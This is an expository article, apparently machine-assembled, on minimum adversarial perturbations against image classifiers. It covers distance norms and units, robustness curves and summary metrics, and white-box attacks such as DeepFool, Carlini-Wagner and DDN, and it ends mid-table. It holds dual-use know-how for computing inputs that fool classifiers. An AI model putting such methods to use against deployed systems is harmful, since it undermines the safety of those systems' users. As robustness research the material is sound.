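# Minimum adversarial perturbation in white-box, query-based and transfer attacks

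## Adversarial perturbations, distances and the three kinds of attack

An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually small, that an attacker computes and applies to a machine-learning model's input to make the model give a wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the changed picture often looks the same to a person as the original. The minimum adversarial perturbation is the smallest change that works, and its size is a natural measure of how robust the classifier is on that picture. Attackers rarely find it exactly. How close they get depends a good deal on whether they can look inside the model, can only send it inputs, or have to compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it also works on the target.

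A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and computes a score, called a logit, for every class it has learned. It predicts the class with the highest logit. Each possible image is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. The classifier divides this space among the classes, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest logits are equal. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that moves it across this boundary.

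Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They moved each pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by about one of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image. A person still sees a panda in the altered picture. GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled it a gibbon with high confidence, according to OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017).

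The idea is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces it to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li and to work from 2004 on getting spam past linear filters. In 2013 two groups independently developed general methods of attack using gradients. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files by changing a file to lower the classifier's score while staying within a maximum distance of the original. They also considered an attacker who lacks the classifier and trains a surrogate on similar data. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen class, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They noticed that a fair share of their examples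 also fooled separately trained networks, even those trained on entirely different images.

### The minimum and its units

Let x be an image, y its correct class, and fₖ(x) the logit that the classifier gives to class k. The minimum adversarial perturbation is the δ that solves the following problem, here in essentially the form that Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, give it:

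minimise ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to argmaxₖ fₖ(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ being a valid image.

The first condition requires some class other than y to have the highest logit. The second keeps every pixel value within its permitted range. If the classifier already misclassifies x, the minimum is zero, so many studies attack only correctly classified images. The minimum depends on the image, the classifier and the way size is measured. For a deep network, the exact solution is generally infeasible to compute and need not be unique, as Szegedy and colleagues pointed out.

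The symbol ‖δ‖ₚ stands for a norm, a rule for turning a list of changes into a single size. Four are in common use:

- L0 counts the values that change at all.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

Minimising L0 tends to give sparse perturbations that touch few values, and minimising L∞ gives dense ones that touch nearly all of them.

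Two perturbations with the same norm can differ greatly in structure, so a small norm is only a rough guide to how hard a perturbation is to see. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) gave their attacks on photographs an L1 budget of 20, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. That budget allows an attack to move twenty values across the full range, or 5,100 values by 1/255 each. L1 attacks have a reputation for making a few large changes, but they mostly still worked when Shirian and colleagues capped the change to any one value and kept the budget the same. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary (not specially hardened) model, caps of 32/255 or tighter preserved a median 97% of the original success, while the largest single change shrank by a median 80%.

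Units cause more confusion than norms do. Classifiers rescale pixel values before processing them, some to the range 0 to 1, others to −1 to 1 or −3 to 3, and many papers report perturbation sizes after the rescaling. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues give the panda's perturbation as 0.007, which equals about one pixel step after GoogLeNet's own conversion, but a reader who assumed a 0 to 1 scale would calculate nearly two. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *RoBIC*, call reporting sizes after rescaling a mistake because it prevents fair comparison. They use the root mean square change per value on the original 0 to 255 scale, which is what "distortion" means from here on. If every value moves by 3 steps up or down, the distortion is 3.

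Many results in the literature are L2 norms on the 0 to 1 scale. To convert one, multiply by 255 and divide by the square root of N, the number of values in the image:

distortion = 255 × ‖δ‖₂ / √N.

Images from ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, typically enter the classifier at 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, so N = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 and √N is about 388. An L2 norm of 1 then equals a distortion of 0.66, and a norm of 0.5 equals 0.33. Images in CIFAR-10, a smaller and widely used dataset, are 32 by 32 pixels and have 1/49 as many values, so the same norm of 0.5 equals a distortion of 2.3, seven times as much.

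A distortion can be below 1, even though a stored image holds only whole numbers, because it is an average over all the values in the image. For example, changing about 6,000 of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph by one step each gives a distortion of 0.2. Most attacks compute with fractional values and ignore the restriction to whole numbers. Maho and colleagues also count this as an error, because the attacker has to submit an image, and rounding may push a perturbation that only just works back across the boundary.

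### A classifier simple enough to solve

With two classes and a linear model the minimum has an exact formula, and much of the later argument about harder models leans on it. Let g(x) = w·x + b be the difference between the two logits, where w is a list of weights, one per pixel value. The boundary is the flat surface on which g is zero. To reach it from x, a perturbation δ has to satisfy w·δ = −g(x). A perturbation of given L2 length changes g the most when it points straight along w, or straight against it, so the shortest one does exactly that, and its length is

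|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

This is the perpendicular distance from the point to the surface. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extends the formula to many classes by computing the distance to the boundary with each rival class and taking the smallest.

If the attacker instead moves at an angle θ to the minimum perturbation, a step of length t changes g by t‖w‖cos θ, so the distance to the boundary is the minimum distance divided by cos θ. The required perturbation is twice the minimum length at 60 degrees and about ten times the minimum at 84 degrees. At 90 degrees, no perturbation reaches the boundary, whatever its length.

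Suppose an image has two pixel values, with w = (3, 4) and g(x) = 10. The length of w is 5, so the minimum L2 perturbation has length 10 / 5 = 2, and it changes the values by −1.2 and −1.6. An attacker who changes only the first value moves in a direction with cos θ = 3/5 and needs a perturbation of length 2 / 0.6 = 3.33. The minimum L∞ perturbation is 1.43, reached by lowering both values by that amount. The minimum L1 perturbation is 2.5, reached by lowering only the second value, which has the larger weight.

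In high dimensions, the cosine between w and a random direction is typically around 1/√N, or 1/388 for an ImageNet photograph, and half of all random directions lead away from the boundary. Random noise therefore has to be hundreds of times larger than a well-aimed perturbation to flip a linear classifier. Experiments show a similar gap for real networks, which are not linear. On small images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with perturbations whose root mean square size was about 0.06 on the 0 to 1 scale. Random noise of size 1 made the digits barely readable, but 51% of the classifications were still correct.

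Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear case to explain why such small changes suffice. If every value moves by ε in the direction that its weight favours, the logit difference shifts by ε times the average weight magnitude times N. Each value contributes only a little, but all 150,528 contributions have the same sign, so they add up. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

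When the boundary curves, the formula holds only approximately and only near the image. The minimum L2 perturbation still has two properties, at least where the boundary is smooth and no pixel value has reached the end of its range. It ends on the boundary, so shrinking it even slightly makes it fail, and it meets the boundary at a right angle. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) uses these properties as a check and finds that perturbations from the DeepFool attack do not reliably meet the boundary at a right angle, so they are not always minimal. Passing the check would not prove that a perturbation is minimal, since a more distant part of the boundary can also be at a right angle to the line from the image.

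Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum perturbation, so an adversarial example at distortion 0.5 proves that the minimum is 0.5 or less. A failed attack gives no lower bound, because a better search might have succeeded. Only a mathematical proof can rule out every smaller perturbation. Scionis and colleagues conclude that when a model withstands an attack, the result alone cannot show whether the model is strong or the attack is weak. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that even implementations of the same attack can produce significantly different results.

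### What each attacker knows and pays

The minimum adversarial perturbation doesn't depend on the attacker's access to the model, because the decision boundary is in the same place for every attacker. OpenAI's account gives the thought experiment of a model that reports probabilities and is then changed to report only its top class. The attacker can no longer tell which way to change an image, but the model still misclassifies every image that it misclassified before. Access does affect the attacker's search, and therefore the size of the perturbation it finds.

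A white-box attacker has the model itself, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute gradients, which measure how much the logits change for a small change in each pixel value. In the linear case the gradient is w, so computing it once gives the best direction. In a deep network the gradient changes with the input, so the attacker has to keep recomputing it. Cinà and colleagues measure this computation in forward passes (computing the output) plus backward passes (computing the gradient), because counting steps would make attacks that do a lot of work in each step look more efficient than they are. NIST acknowledges that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but says it is made to test a system against the worst case.

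A query-based attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In a score-based attack, the outputs are logits or probabilities. With logits, the attacker could recover w for a linear model by changing one pixel value at a time, which takes 150,529 queries for an ImageNet-sized input. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attack that estimates slopes coordinate by coordinate. Other attacks use fewer queries by sampling random directions. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the predicted class. Given a direction that leads to an error, the attacker can still locate a crossing by repeated halving, and a dozen queries narrow a range of 255 to less than 0.1. Finding a good direction takes most of the queries, because the attacker learns from each one only which side of the boundary a point lies on. *How to choose your best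 allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) puts the typical total at thousands of queries, for a distortion still much higher than a white-box attacker needs.

A transfer attacker has full access to a different model, the source, that performs the same task as the target. The source may be a public model, or one that the attacker has trained on similar data or on the target's answers. The attacker computes a perturbation on the source and applies it to the target. If both models were linear, with weights w′ for the source and w for the target, the attacker would move along w′, while the shortest perturbation lies along w. The perturbation would then have to be 1/cos θ times as long as the minimum, where θ is the angle between w′ and w. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon likewise measure transfer by taking only the direction from the source and finding the shortest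 step along it that fools the target. They assume that an oracle supplies the length of that step, which favours the attacker, though a real attacker can come close with a few queries. An attacker who can make no queries has to guess the length, and will either fall short or overshoot.

Much of the literature calls both query-based and transfer attacks "black-box". It is better to keep them separate because they rely on very different resources, with query-based attacks needing queries to the target model and transfer attacks needing a surrogate model.

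Attacks also differ in their goal. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. A fixed-budget attack sets a maximum size ε in advance and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it, usually by maximising a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Biggio and colleagues favoured a fixed budget because a slight shift of the decision threshold can thwart an example that only just crosses the boundary, so a real attacker would rather be well inside the wrong region. A minimum-norm attack is more direct for measuring a model, because the smallest perturbation found for each image shows whether the attack succeeds at any given budget. The results across images therefore give a full curve of success rate against perturbation size. A fixed-budget attack can produce the same information if it is repeated with different budgets to find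 the smallest that works, as Dong and colleagues do.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack requires a particular one. The untargeted minimum is the smallest of the targeted minima over all the wrong classes, so a targeted result is always a valid upper bound on it, though possibly a loose one. Szegedy and colleagues made AlexNet label a varied set of photographs "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the distortion averaged 0.0065 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255. The true minimum for each image would be the same or smaller if any wrong class were accepted.

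Some target models have undergone adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it to classify the resulting adversarial examples correctly. This makes the model more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. The robust ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* (2026) classify 50% to 84% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 94% for a reference model with standard training.

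## How success against distortion is measured and plotted

To evaluate a model, researchers attack a set of test images, often a thousand or more. For each image, they record the distortion of the smallest successful perturbation the attack found. They usually then plot the share of images on which the attack succeeds at each distortion, a curve known as the operating characteristic.

### From distances to a curve

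The recipe is short. Run the attack on every image, record the smallest distortion at which it succeeded, and sort the results. The curve starts at the left edge of the plot and steps up by 1/n each time the distortion reaches one of the recorded values, where n is the number of images. In symbols, if dᵢ is the value recorded for image i,

P(D) = (number of images with dᵢ ≤ D) / n.

Suppose an attack on five images succeeds at distortions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. The success rate is 20% at 0.1, rises to 60% at 0.2 because two images share that value, and reaches 80% at 0.5 and 100% at 1.0. The median distortion is 0.2.

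The robustness curve is the same plot upside down. It shows accuracy under attack, which here starts at 100%, falls to 80% at 0.1, 40% at 0.2 and 20% at 0.5, and reaches zero at 1.0. The area beneath it is

1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4,

which is also the mean of the five distances. The two always agree, because each image adds a horizontal strip of height 1/n that runs from zero to that image's distance.

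Every recorded distance is an upper bound on the true minimum, so the model's real accuracy under attack lies on or below the plotted robustness curve. More computation can lower the curve but not raise it, provided that the smallest distance found for each image is kept. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation by comparing a quick evaluation of a new model, at 4,000 forward and backward passes per image, with a full evaluation of an established one at 12,000. If the new model's curve is already lower, they reject the model, since further passes cannot raise its curve.

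### When an attack fails

Suppose the attack finds no adversarial example for the fifth image. The operating characteristic then levels off at 80%. The median is still 0.2, because the third-smallest distance has not changed. The mean, however, depends on how the failure is counted. Leaving it out gives 0.25, so the model looks less robust because the attack did worse. Treating it as an infinite distance makes the mean infinite, and replacing it with some large value, say 5, gives 1.2, which mostly reflects the choice of 5.

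A single failure can still change the median. If the attack failed on the easiest image, the one at 0.1, the median would rise to 0.5. But in a set of 1,000 images, one failure shifts the median by at most one place in the order, and the median exists as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images.

*Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) averages distortion over successful attacks only, on the grounds that distortion makes no sense for a failure. Its results show how this average can mislead. Against an adversarially trained ImageNet model, the Carlini–Wagner attack, a minimum-norm method, succeeded on 95% of images with a mean L2 norm of 6.43. A variant that shapes the perturbation to follow the image's texture looks slightly better by mean norm alone, at 6.22, but it succeeded on only 75% of images, failing five times as often.

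Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the picture with one of another class. A failure therefore means that the attack is flawed. They advise extending the horizontal axis until success reaches 100%, and they also use the plot to catch other mistakes. Success should never fall as the allowed distortion grows. A curve made from sorted distances cannot fall, but one made from separate runs of a fixed-budget attack can, and a dip probably means that the attack is flawed. No model can beat random guessing once the L∞ budget reaches half the pixel range, because the attacker can then turn any picture solid grey.

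Well before that, the perturbations on the plot are no longer small in any useful sense. Carlini and colleagues note that L∞ noise of 0.2 on a 0 to 1 scale makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that the closest pair of images from different classes differed by 0.27 in L∞ among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, but by only 0.07 in a set of German traffic signs. A modest perturbation budget for one dataset can therefore be far too large for another.

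### Choices that move the curve

Two groups can run the same attack on the same model and publish different curves. One reason is what they do with images that the model gets wrong before any attack. The benchmark RoBIC, by Maho and colleagues, counts each of these as a success at distortion zero, so its robustness curve starts at the model's clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attack only correctly classified images, so every model starts at 100%. Dong and colleagues report both versions, calling the first accuracy and the second (turned upside down) attack success rate. The conversion is simple:

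accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate on correctly classified images).

Counting images that were misclassified before the attack as successes can change which defence looks more robust. Dong and colleagues ran the DeepFool attack on CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ budget of 8/255. RSE, a defence that adds random noise inside the network, kept an accuracy of 35.9%, while Convex, a model trained to satisfy a provable bound, kept 32.9%. RSE is therefore ahead when all images count. But RSE started at 86.1% and Convex at 66.3%, so the attack overturned about 58% of RSE's correct answers and 50% of Convex's, which puts Convex ahead when the initial errors are excluded.

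Both conventions are valid. Including images the model already misclassifies describes how it would perform in use, but mixes accuracy with robustness. Excluding them separates the two, but tests each model on a different set of images, and a less accurate model probably keeps the easier ones. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) defines another version, the margin curve, which counts any change of prediction, whether the original was right or wrong. It needs no labels, because it measures only how far the images are from the nearest boundary.

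The horizontal axis also needs a consistent scale, because the same nominal L2 budget allows six times as much distortion on a model whose inputs run from 0 to 1 as on one whose inputs run from −3 to 3. RoBIC avoids this problem by measuring distortion on the original 0 to 255 scale.

RoBIC also rounds each perturbed image to whole pixel values. This is a serious constraint at the distortions that matter for ordinary models, because rounding erases a perturbation that changes every value by 0.2. Rounding can never lower the true minimum distortion, since whole-number images are a subset of the points an attack could otherwise use. Maho and colleagues round once at the end of a white-box attack. For query-based attacks, they got better results by rounding at every iteration, so that the search works with images it could actually submit.

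The last difficulty is that fixed-budget attacks do not minimize the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues run such an attack with several budgets and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image, which gives a curve with a few wide steps. Carlini and colleagues and Dong and colleagues instead recommend a binary search, which tries a smaller budget after a success and a larger one after a failure. Ten halvings narrow the range about a thousandfold, but each requires running the attack again. The search also assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget will succeed at any larger one, which is usually true of heuristic attacks but not guaranteed.

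An attack's step size can matter as much as its budget, and the best step size for an image near the boundary is too small for an image far from it. RoBIC's "best effort" mode therefore searches over all the settings separately for each image and keeps whichever gives the smallest successful distortion. The resulting curve no longer depends on a single choice of settings for all images. Maho and colleagues judged this search too computationally demanding to run for a whole collection of attacks, so they chose one fast white-box attack and one fast decision-based attack, each with few settings to search, and plotted them separately.

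The full protocol uses both methods to attack each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images at 224 by 224 pixels. Evaluating a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, took 43 seconds per image. By the paper's measurements, the benchmarks that used larger collections of attacks took 48 seconds, 200 seconds or too long to finish.

The curve also depends on how many iterations or queries the attack uses. Dong and colleagues therefore plot a second graph, which shows accuracy against the number of iterations or queries at a fixed distortion budget. Two models may both end at zero accuracy, one after 10 iterations and the other after 100. An ordinary curve of success against distortion, drawn at 100 iterations, would show no difference between them at that budget.

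### Reducing the curve to one number

A leaderboard needs one number per model, and each of the usual candidates loses something. Compare the five images above with a second model on which every image has a distance of exactly 0.4:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.4 for all five |
| Accuracy at distortion 0.2 | 40% | 100% |
| Accuracy at distortion 0.5 | 20% | 0% |
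| Median | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Area under the robustness curve | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Model B is far better at 0.2, worse at 0.5, better by the median and equal by the area.

Accuracy at one budget is the most common summary. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them gave results for a single budget. The standard leaderboard, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), also fixes the budget, at 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. These values come from earlier papers, which chose them so that the correct label should stay the same throughout the permitted region. At that budget, *RobustBench* runs AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, each applied only to the images that survived the previous ones. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential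 misalignment* (2026) still uses AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy.

With a fixed budget, everyone tests the same perturbation limit, and the evaluation can stop working on an image as soon as one attack succeeds. The drawback is that the score can't distinguish between models whose accuracy has already fallen to zero. In tests by Dong and colleagues, an iterative gradient attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced both an ordinary CIFAR-10 model and one with a defence called DeepDefense to 0.0% accuracy. But the median perturbation the attack needed was 0.002 for the ordinary model and only about half that, 0.001, for the defended one.

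The median requires no choice of budget and can be computed even when some attacks fail, but it reflects only the middle of the distribution. Raising the value for model A's hardest image from 1.0 to 100 would leave its median at 0.2. The median can also mislead when misclassified images count as zero. One ImageNet defence tested by Dong and colleagues classified only 49.0% of unaltered images correctly, so its median would be zero however robust it was on the images it classified correctly.

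The area includes every image, so the hardest images dominate it. The single image at 1.0 supplies half of model A's area. The integral also needs a cut-off for images on which the attack fails. Scionis and colleagues stop it at the distortion where the strongest combination of attacks in their pool brings accuracy to zero, so each failed image adds a strip of that full width. They build their optimality index from this area and caution that it does not show whether a model is stronger at small or large perturbations. Much of the area may come from distortions of no practical interest.

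### Half-distortion

Maho and colleagues propose a fourth measure, the half-distortion, which is the distortion at which accuracy under attack falls to half of the model's clean accuracy. For a model with 80% clean accuracy, this is the distortion at which accuracy falls to 40%. It equals the median distance over the images that the model classifies correctly, so it doesn't reflect clean accuracy, which they report separately.

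They add a claim about the shape of the whole curve. Writing η(D) for accuracy at distortion D, they found that their curves roughly followed

η(D) = η(0) e^(−λD),

the formula for radioactive decay. Each equal increase in distortion removes the same fraction of the images that are still standing, and λ sets the rate. Accuracy has halved when e^(−λD) = 1/2, which gives

D_half = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 / λ.

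A model with a clean accuracy of 80% and a half-distortion of 0.15 has a λ of about 4.6, and its accuracy should be 40% at a distortion of 0.15, 20% at 0.30 and 10% at 0.45. If the formula holds, clean accuracy and half-distortion determine the curve, and the mean distance of the correctly classified images is 1/λ, or 1.44 times the half-distortion.

Maho and colleagues report an average R² of 99%, meaning that the formula accounts for 99% of the variation in the measured curves. That is a good fit, but R² tends to be high for any formula that falls when the data fall. Even for a straight-line drop from full accuracy to zero, the best-fitting exponential has an R² of about 92%, and the half-distortion calculated from that fit would be 15% too low. Because 99% is an average, the formula may also fit some individual models less well.

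At the left-hand end of the curve, where D is small, the formula predicts that lost accuracy grows in proportion to distortion, and independent measurements support this. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, measured this loss of accuracy for many kinds of network and found that it grew as a power of the perturbation size. For ImageNet models under a single-step gradient attack, the exponent was between 0.9 and 1.1 up to a size of 0.2 on the 0 to 255 scale, where an exponent of 1 would mean exact proportionality. Their explanation is that a network always has some images whose top two logits are nearly equal, and the number of images with a gap below a small threshold is proportional to the threshold.

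The exponent depends on the attack, however. When Cubuk and colleagues used a single-step attack targeting the class with the lowest predicted probability, the exponent rose to between 1.8 and 2.5. This gives a curve that starts out flat, which an exponential cannot do.

Adversarial training can bend the curve at larger distortions. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for models trained on two sets of small greyscale images against perturbations of up to 0.1 in L∞, and both curves changed slope at about that size. Training may have pushed the boundary only just beyond the budget, in which case a model would score well at that budget but have little robustness past it. Of the 16 models in RoBIC, 14 were trained without adversarial examples, so the 99% average is weak evidence about adversarially trained models. This does not affect the half-distortion if one reads it directly from the curve.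 The formula matters only for calculating the half-distortion from a fitted λ or for predicting accuracy at other distortions.

### Curves that cross

A score at a single distortion budget would be enough to rank models if their ranking were the same at every distortion. Under the exponential formula, this is nearly true. The ranking of two models with equal clean accuracy would never change, and that of any other pair would change at most once. For example, a model with 80% clean accuracy and a half-distortion of 0.15 would be more accurate than one with 60% and 2.5 only up to a distortion of 0.07. These accuracies and half-distortions are close to RoBIC's figures for a ResNet-50 with standard training and one with adversarial training.

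The curves of two classifiers can cross repeatedly. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. Their construction uses points on a line and two thresholds, so it doesn't depend on any special property of neural networks.

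They also found curves that cross among published CIFAR-10 models, all small networks. At an L∞ budget of 1/255, the model with standard adversarial training had the lowest error of four robust models, at 38%, while the others ranged from 42% to 54%. It was third at 4/255 and last at 8/255, where its error was 92%. Papers commonly use budgets in this range. Dong and colleagues saw a similar reversal between two adversarially trained models. TRADES did better than PGD-AT at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but worse at 0.15 (about 38/255), which is far outside the usual range.

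Both studies used a few attacks, so a crossing could arise because an attack happened to work poorly on one model at some budgets. Scionis and colleagues published a stronger test in July 2026. They ran AutoAttack on 20 robust CIFAR-10 models and 10 robust ImageNet models at ten budgets and ranked the models at each budget. Under L2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget varied. Under L∞, all 10 ImageNet models moved at least two places.

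Ranks exaggerate the instability somewhat. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models had accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a change of less than two percentage points could move a model past four others. With 1,000 test images, the sampling error on each accuracy is about 1.5 points, so some of the rank changes are probably noise among models that are practically tied.

Two models can still rank differently depending on whether they are compared at a single budget, as on a leaderboard, or by the area under the curve. One CIFAR-10 model was trained against L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations together, and another against L∞ perturbations alone. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the L∞ model scored 71.1% and the mixed model 58.9%. The curves crossed at larger budgets, and the area under the curve was larger for the mixed model, though only by about 1.5%.

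For L∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair that changed order solely above the standard budget. Much of the L∞ reordering therefore probably happens at smaller distortions, where clean accuracy still strongly affects the ranking. A fixed-budget L∞ score seems to be a fair guide to results at somewhat larger budgets, but a poorer one at smaller budgets.

Changing the norm can reorder models even more than changing the budget. For a single linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the horizontal axis, because the L1, L2 and L∞ distances to a flat boundary are in a fixed ratio, as Göpfert and colleagues prove. But the ratio differs between classifiers, so two linear classifiers can have curves that cross in L2 and not in L∞. With a curved boundary, the shape of the curve can also change. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola, so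 the L2 curve jumped from no errors to all errors at a single distortion, while the L1 and L∞ curves climbed gradually. Among the 20 CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues ranked by area, the best under L∞ was in the bottom half under each of the other three norms.

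## How white-box attacks find small perturbations

A deep network's gradient changes from point to point, so a white-box attacker has to search for a small perturbation step by step. The perturbation must move the image across the decision boundary but also stay short, and these aims conflict. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) explain why this is harder than attacking within a fixed budget. An attacker with a budget can rescale any perturbation that grows too long, but no such simple correction puts an image on the far side of a curved boundary. The main attack designs differ in how they handle this difficulty.

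### DeepFool

DeepFool applies the distance formula for linear classifiers repeatedly. With two classes, let g(x) be the difference between their logits. At each step the attack replaces g with its tangent at the current point and moves to where the tangent reaches zero:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − g(xᵢ) ∇g(xᵢ) / ‖∇g(xᵢ)‖².

This is Newton's method for finding a root, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note. DeepFool stops as soon as the predicted class changes. Because its steps often converge to the boundary without crossing it, the attack lengthens the final perturbation by 2%.

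With more than two classes, the attack estimates the distance to each other class by dividing the gap between the two logits by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then steps towards the nearest class. For L∞, it divides by the L1 length of that difference and moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount.

DeepFool usually needs fewer than three steps, but each step computes a separate gradient for every rival class it considers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so implementations usually consider only the most likely few. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's length. The fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, needed 4.7% to fool the model on 90% of images.

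Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the minimum. For example, suppose an image has two pixel values, u and v, and g = 4 − u² − v², so the boundary is a circle of radius 2. From the point (1, 0), the nearest boundary point is (2, 0), at a distance of 1. But g is 3 and its gradient is (−2, 0), so the DeepFool step has length 1.5 and ends at (2.5, 0), past the boundary. The attack stops because the class has changed, and the perturbation is at least 50% longer than the minimum. A few bisection steps along the same line would remove the excess, but the original method doesn't include them.

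The error can be large enough to make an undefended network seem fairly robust. Rony and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with standard training and measured its accuracy at an L2 norm of 0.5 (a distortion of 2.3). Accuracy was 38.3% under DeepFool and 0.1% under their own attack, DDN. On an adversarially trained network, DeepFool's median distortion was 4.4, compared with 2.7 for DDN.

### Carlini–Wagner

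Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, combine the two aims in one quantity, as Szegedy and colleagues had done earlier with a different loss. In its untargeted form, the attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ),

where h is the lead of the correct class's logit over the best rival, or zero once that lead is gone. The constant c sets how much crossing the boundary matters relative to staying close.

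Most of the computation goes into choosing c. If c is too small, the attack finds a short perturbation that doesn't fool the model. If it is too large, the first steps head straight for the boundary without keeping the perturbation short. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were longer. Carlini and Wagner therefore run a binary search for the smallest c that works, with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value tried. The smallest working c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best over all values of c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

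The attack also has to keep every pixel value in range. Carlini and Wagner write each pixel value of the altered image as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over w. Clipping the values inside the objective instead can get the search stuck, because the gradient is zero for a value far past its limit.

They compared seven versions of the loss and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss most often suggested in earlier work. Its gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and about ½ at the nearest adversarial example, roughly 500,000 times larger. A weight on this loss that is large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary. Logit differences change much more evenly during the search, so a single weight can work throughout.

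Gradient descent can still get stuck in a local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner suggest restarting from several random points near the image. With the L∞ norm, the search also swings back and forth between the two largest changes, because the norm depends only on the largest one and the gradient reduces it while letting the second largest grow. Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack therefore penalises every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fit under it.

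The full search is slow. Rony and colleagues ran it with nine values of c, and even with early stopping it took an average of 21,309 gradient computations on ImageNet and more than 35 hours for 1,000 images. They also found that no single c worked for all images. On the digits, the best value ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, and it was often higher for adversarially trained models. Later attacks such as PDGD, PDPGD and ALMA keep a penalty but adjust its weight during the run, so they don't need the outer search.

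### DDN and FMN

DDN, short for decoupled direction and norm, has no penalty weight. It keeps a radius ε, and each iteration does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, rescale it to a set length and add it to the perturbation.
2. Multiply ε by 0.95 if the model already misclassified the image, and by 1.05 if it did not.
3. Rescale the perturbation to length ε, and clip the image to the valid range.

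DDN returns the shortest successful perturbation it has found. Rescaling the gradient removes the problem that Carlini and Wagner found with cross-entropy, because only the gradient's direction matters. The radius depends only on the predicted class.

Once the direction settles, the perturbation alternates between the two sides of the boundary. Each pair of one success and one failure multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the radius slowly shrinks and the attack tries slightly shorter perturbations. The 5% rate is based on the pixel scale. Starting from an L2 norm of 1, a hundred reductions of 5% bring the radius down to about 0.006, or 1.5/255, which is small enough to find an adversarial example that changes one pixel value by one level.

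Each iteration requires one forward and one backward pass. Rony and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images that an Inception v3 network classified correctly. The distortions below are calculated from their L2 norms, using the network's input size of 299 by 299 pixels.

| Attack | Gradient computations | Success | Median distortion | Mean distortion of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
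| Carlini–Wagner, full search | 21,309 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
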